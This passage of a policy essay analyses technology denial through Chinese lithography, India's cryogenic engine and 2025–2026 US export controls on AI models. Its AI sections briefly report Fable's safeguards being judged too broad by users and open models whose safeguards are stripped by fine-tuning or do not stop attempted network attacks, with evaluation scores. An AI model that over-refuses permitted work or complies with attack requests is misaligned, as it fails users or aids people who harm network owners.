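| 2018 | ASML, in mass production | 250 watts |
| 2026 | Langdao Silex, China, prototype | Over 15 watts |

Former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory founded Langdao Silex in 2024. The company showed its prototype at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. The company says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and that commercial production is three to five years away.

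The company appears to measure power at the point where the light is produced, while ASML measures the light that remains after mirrors collect it. The specifications fit this reading, because the prototype's 1,000-watt laser turns a little over 2 percent of its energy into EUV light, or about 20 watts. At that rate, 250 watts would need a laser of at least 12,500 watts, even without losses in the mirrors. ASML and its suppliers took 11 years to get from 10 watts to 250. A Chinese company might do it faster, since it knows the method works and can skip the alternatives Western companies tried. At the Western pace, it would reach 250 watts in 2037.

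China also has a complete prototype machine, which a secret project in Shenzhen finished in early 2025, Reuters reported that December. According to Asia Times, which relayed the details, the machine fills nearly an entire factory floor, and the team that built it included former ASML engineers. The government wants it to produce chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes the machine as the result of a six-year government push and says the former ASML engineers were critical to it. The telecommunications company Huawei coordinates the work, which involves thousands of engineers, according to StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors*.

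This kind of recruitment fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that people carry knowledge that documents lack. They also expect a few recruits to bring only part of that knowledge, and the dates for the first chips will be a fair test of this. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a commercially viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be publicizing prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. He said China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

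China has come closer with DUV. According to a July 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a state-owned Shanghai company called Aishengna had begun making immersion machines, the most capable DUV type. Aishengna has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and absorbed teams from earlier Chinese companies. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were still far from matching ASML's.

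The record of SMEE, one of those earlier companies, is a reason for caution. In The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*, an unnamed industry expert said that SMEE had spent about ten years promising a machine for 28-nanometre chips "in half a year". The best machine it had put into mass production was for 90-nanometre chips, and was rumoured to work so badly that Chinese factories kept buying from ASML.

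Those factories already have a partial substitute for EUV in the DUV machines that ASML supplied. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes chips of the 5- and 7-nanometre classes by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. The same expert said this costs several times as much as using EUV. The extra cost matters a great deal to a company selling phones but much less to a government that wants a limited number of chips for its own use. That is one reason the United States also restricts sales of finished AI chips to China.

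ASML has in practice been the only supplier of EUV machines since about 2018, when chipmakers began using them for mass production. No independent supplier had appeared by November 2026, and governments have tightened their export controls. The first sale to China fell through in 2019 after American pressure on the Dutch government, and Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

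### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. This combination gives more push per kilogram of fuel than any other in regular use, so rocket builders choose it for the upper stages that carry heavy satellites towards high orbits. The engine is difficult to build because hydrogen has to stay below about −253 °C to remain liquid, while the flame a few millimetres away is above 3,000 °C. It needs pumps that work in extreme cold and a combustion chamber cooled by hydrogen flowing through fine channels in its wall.

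Joining the inner and outer layers of a rocket engine's chamber wall is one of the steps that are hard to learn from documents. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) first tried electroforming, which grows the outer layer with an electric current. It tested one chamber at about 60 percent of full thrust and then gave up the method. For a later and larger engine, it used brazing, which joins the layers with a melted filler metal, and based the chamber on Russian engine technology, according to an ISRO engineer in Frontline's *Russian route*.

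In 1983, an Indian team recommended that the country develop its own engine with about 10 tonnes of thrust, partly because it expected export controls to block a purchase (ORF's *GSLV success a major technology boost*). The government hesitated for years and then looked abroad. The United States and Japan would not share their engines, and France wanted 10 billion rupees for its own, according to Thakur. The Soviet space organization Glavkosmos asked for 2.35 billion rupees and would teach India how to make the engines. India signed with Glavkosmos in January 1991.

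The American objection rested on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement that a group of Western countries and Japan made in 1987 to limit exports of missile technology. It had no means of enforcement, and the Soviet Union was not a member. But in November 1990 Congress changed American law to require sanctions against those who broke the MTCR's rules, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article. On 11 May 1992 the State Department imposed a two-year ban on trade that required American licences with Glavkosmos and ISRO, according to FAS's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992).

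The case for treating the engine as missile technology was weak. A rocket that launches satellites can in principle carry a warhead, but liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that used it could not stay ready for long. India had also tested a longer-range missile, the Agni, in 1989, and it did not use such an engine.

The sanctions alone did not stop the transfer, and Russia kept the contract for another year. In 1993 President Clinton pressed Boris Yeltsin to cancel the transfer of know-how, and the Russian government agreed in return for a place in the American space station and a share of the satellite launch market. Under the new terms, Russia sold India seven finished engines but did not teach it how to make them, according to The Space Review.

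ISRO began work on its own engine that year, but the engine failed to ignite on its first flight in April 2010, SpaceNews reported. The Indian government told parliament in Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014) that the engine put a 1,982-kilogram communications satellite into the planned orbit on 5 January 2014. This was 21 years after the transfer was cancelled and 31 years after the report that recommended building the engine in India.

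ISRO's leaders blamed the length of the effort on "the denial of it to India", Frontline reported. Denial was probably the main cause, since the Russians would have taught the brazing and much else, but other things slowed the work. In 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who ran the cryogenic project, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* lists the affair and the American embargo among the reasons for the delay. The Russian engines also made the work somewhat less urgent, because India could fly its new rocket with them from 2001 while its own engineers were still testing. India paid a European company to launch most of its heavier satellites.

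India also had a fixed standard to meet. The American engine it had asked for first flew in the 1960s, and an engine that good was enough to launch a two-tonne satellite, so American improvements did not prolong India's dependence. The standard China has to meet is still rising, because ASML is working on a 1,000-watt light source, four times as powerful as the one China has yet to match, and chipmakers will use all of that power.

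### Did denial protect the lead or pay for the substitute?

In all three cases, the follower decided to stop depending on its suppliers long before it could. India's engineers wanted their own engine eight years before the government signed with Glavkosmos. China was buying British engine technology to build an engine industry that would make such purchases unnecessary. China's six-year push for an EUV machine began at about the time the first ASML sale fell through. A supplier in this position can still withhold something valuable, but it will struggle to get lasting promises in return for it, because the customer plans to stop buying.

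Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that new American restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Zhang (2026) reported this in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML expected about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a strong interest in this argument, as does the Chinese government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, who have no such interest, also found that Chinese firms did more research at home after the American chip controls.

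China had been working on lithography machines and jet engines for years while foreigners were still selling them. Those sales did not end China's efforts, but they did deprive them of customers. Chinese chip factories had little reason to struggle with SMEE's machine when they could order one from ASML. A ban removes that choice, so the factories' engineers have to help the domestic supplier find and fix the machine's faults. This may matter more than additional state money, because tacit knowledge comes from use. Spending $22 billion did not produce a reliable fighter engine in five years.

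The effect of denying a technology depends on how far the follower is from making its own. Denying China EUV machines has probably gained the United States and its allies more time than it has lost them. China would have tried to build its own anyway, and SMIC could have been using ASML's for years in the meantime. DUV machines are a harder case because China has started making them. A complete ban would immediately hurt Chinese chipmakers, but it would also give Aishengna a protected market just when it needs one.

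The same trade-off applies to India. The United States used the MTCR's rules to try to prevent India from acquiring the engine. This delayed the engine by some years, but Washington got no promise from India in return. When the United States welcomed India into the MTCR in June 2016, India had been flying its own engine for more than two years.

American legislators have since proposed extending the restrictions to machines already in Chinese factories. The bipartisan MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+. Servicing gives ASML leverage over equipment it sold years ago, but if its engineers left, Chinese factories would have a strong reason to learn to do the repairs themselves. Some have been stockpiling equipment. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing its sovereignty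 and the economic risks to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

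## AI model weights and access, 2025 to 2026

An AI model is far easier to copy than the chips it runs on, which are printed by ASML's machines. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. The developer trains the model by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but the finished weights can be stored in a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive.

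Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the model's built-in restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen training examples can strip out a model's safeguards within minutes (cited in Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

A closed model stays on computers its developer controls. Customers receive its answers over the internet but not the model itself, so the developer can cut them off at any time.

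### The rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time. The Commerce Department published the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Eighteen close allies got easier terms than other countries.

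The department exempted weights that anyone could freely download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A company could therefore publish its weights worldwide without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to a single customer in Brazil. The encryption rules of the 1990s had a similar gap, which allowed a program to be exported in a printed book but not on a disk.

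The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each time someone published a better open model, the closed models it overtook would no longer be controlled. The limit on American satellite images of Israel worked on the same principle, but it changed only when officials made a finding. The AI exemption needed no such finding and, unlike the foreign availability test, did not require exporters to prove a case.

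The US AI Diffusion Rule did little to restrict hosted models. Its guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let foreign customers keep using models over the internet unless Washington imposed equal limits at home. The guidelines focused on preventing theft of the weights, and they restricted any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months to narrow, reviewed purposes. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, the threshold would be about 180 kilobytes a second, which is slow for home broadband.

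Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. In November 2026 the department formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights. The department never enforced that control in the 22 months it was legally in force, so nobody can tell whether it would have delayed anyone.

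### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two closed models without using its rule on model weights. The American developer Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and the more specialized Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

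Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone that evening but kept its other models running. Businesses that had built the two models into their daily work were interrupted in the middle of tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these businesses usually had no claim under their contracts, because the government had ordered the withdrawal.

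According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) relays its later explanation that the report came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In effect, it claimed that substitutes were already available. Anthropic had an interest in that claim because it wanted its product back on the market, but the government had published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge the claim.

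On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International customers began to regain access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Compliance Week.

Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. Under the earlier American view, a foreigner who used software running on a computer in the United States was generally not receiving an export. The letter made a service subject to government licensing, at first with no exception for allies.

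France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a Washington research group on European affairs, wrote that customers in Europe and Asia were looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open-weight models gave them one. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* made a similar prediction. Neither gives evidence that many customers left. The interruption lasted eighteen days, about 5 percent of a year, so it took away little of the value of a year's access. It probably harmed the United States more by showing that a cut-off could happen at all, the fear that led Europe to pay for Galileo.

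Protecting against a cut-off also costs less than it did in satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country can afford to train leading models, because training takes billions of dollars and the cost rises every year. But they estimate that a government could run open-weight models on its own computers for its most sensitive work at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what Europe expected to pay for Galileo.

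### How far behind open models are

The value of that insurance depends on how good open models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.

A lag in months shows how long ago closed models had the same scores, but not how much more the newer models can do. Tests of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggest that a few months can matter a great deal.

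| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on attacks against 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component | 32% (24% for the previous best open model) | Much higher |
| Flaws that the model used to run any code it liked, the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
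| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

In July 2026, withholding closed models still denied hostile groups the ability to turn newly found browser flaws into full attacks, but denial had already begun to fail for attacks on poorly defended company networks. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. Ten trials are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and a real company might notice the earlier attempts.

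The table also overstates what a customer would lose by using Kimi K3. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, but ordinary customers use those models with safeguards on. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone who wants to do harm, the practical gap between the two kinds of model is therefore narrower than the gap in scores.

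The other dates in this case are provisional. American companies led the field from the start, but some of them, notably Meta, gave their weights away, so the United States never had the exclusive supply it once had in enriched fuel. The Chinese company DeepSeek was probably the first independent source near the frontier. In January 2025, the month Commerce published its rule, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that since Kimi K3, a country's fallback may be a capable general-purpose system instead of a markedly inferior one. July 2026 is therefore a possible date for the arrival of a good enough free substitute, though nobody has measured how many users would find it adequate.

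### One model or every new one

Under the rule A − S > C, an offer of access holds while the supplied model is worth more than the best substitute by more than the cost of the commitment. We can estimate how long that lasts from how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the newest closed model becomes 10 units more valuable to a government each month, and open models match each closed model after four months, the newest closed model is always worth 40 units more than the best open one.

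| Months after signing | Best open model | Gap if the government gets one model | Gap if it gets each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

If the government counts its commitment as a loss of 15 units a month, the advantage of access to a single model exceeds that loss for two and a half months. With access to each new model, the advantage exceeds the loss for as long as the lag lasts. The difference is larger when the commitment is hard to reverse. A promise that binds for a year means a loss of 180 units, which is more than the total advantage of 80 from one model but less than the 480 from continuing access.

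With a lag of L months and an improvement of g units a month, one model is worth g × L² ÷ 2 in total, while continuing access is worth g × L a month. Doubling the lag therefore doubles the value of continuing access but quadruples the value of a single model. In this example, one model is worth a year's promise only if the lag exceeds six months. AISI's range of four to seven months includes lags above and below six, so the same offer could succeed for cyber work and fail for general use.

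The example assumes that the government keeps gaining from better models. A government that wants help with translation and paperwork may soon have little use for improvements, and then even continuing access loses its value. A government defending its networks has more reason to keep wanting better models, since attackers get them too.

In China Books Review's *Before parity*, a commentator suggests offering China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. If the offer covered only one model, it would lose its value within months, and probably sooner for China, whose own companies build some of the best open models. Restraint in AI development could also leave China further behind the longer it lasted. Continuing access would be worth more, but after the events of June 2026, China would have to trust Washington not to cut it off.

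Friendly governments would have similar doubts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, which would make a sudden cut-off less likely. A guarantee would be worth more if the recipient could also run an open model in an emergency, but a recipient with that fallback would be willing to promise less in return.

The United States has already exchanged access to AI technology for commitments, though much of what it offered was chips and data centres. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It needed American chips even though it had its own open-weight models, the Falcon family.

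### Why the comparison with encryption only partly fits

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that open-weight models raise the problem that defeated the encryption controls, because anyone can copy the file at almost no cost. But PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while it takes 35 H100s to hold Kimi K3's weights at one byte each. The H100 is a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Gomes reports that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Most other countries would have to rent chips or buy them under American rules.

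As computing gets cheaper, the need for scarce chips becomes less of a barrier to any fixed level of performance. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, over the two years to October 2024. Smaller versions of open models already run on conventional servers. The barrier therefore mostly delays the use of the largest models, and the delay shrinks as developers get the same results from smaller ones.

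Encryption programs also stay useful longer than AI models. A 128-bit key that nobody could break in 1999 still protects a message, whereas an open model from 2024 is now far behind current ones. Users of open models therefore depend on whoever decides to publish new ones. China could restrict its companies' future models, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict the use of Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them.

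Industry is also more divided than it was in the 1990s, when most of the companies involved wanted looser encryption rules. A government that wants tighter controls now has allies in the industry. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others published a joint defence of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign it as first published, and were making the opposite case in Washington that week about Chinese open models.

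### The rule of November 2026

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after weights have spread, but only at the right choke points. The Commerce Department acted on similar reasoning on 19 November 2026, when it abolished its control on weights and extended its control on chips in the same rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

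The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the American export control bureau, said a new rule would stop companies from getting round the ban this way. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre can come under the rule long after it bought its chips, if it starts serving such customers.

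The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could hold about 20 copies of Kimi K3, the best open model, so a Chinese company could rent enough to serve a fair number of customers with it without triggering the rule. Training a new leading model takes far more chips. The rule is meant to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

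If the rule works, it will slow the next open models without affecting those already published. Chinese companies now produce many of the leading ones, so holding those companies back would lengthen the lag and raise the value of American access for everyone else. DeepSeek built R1 under severe chip restrictions, which is a reason to doubt that the rule will work well. Some buyers also evade the controls. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

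The bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. It previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it supported a bill in Congress that would have given it that authority (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.
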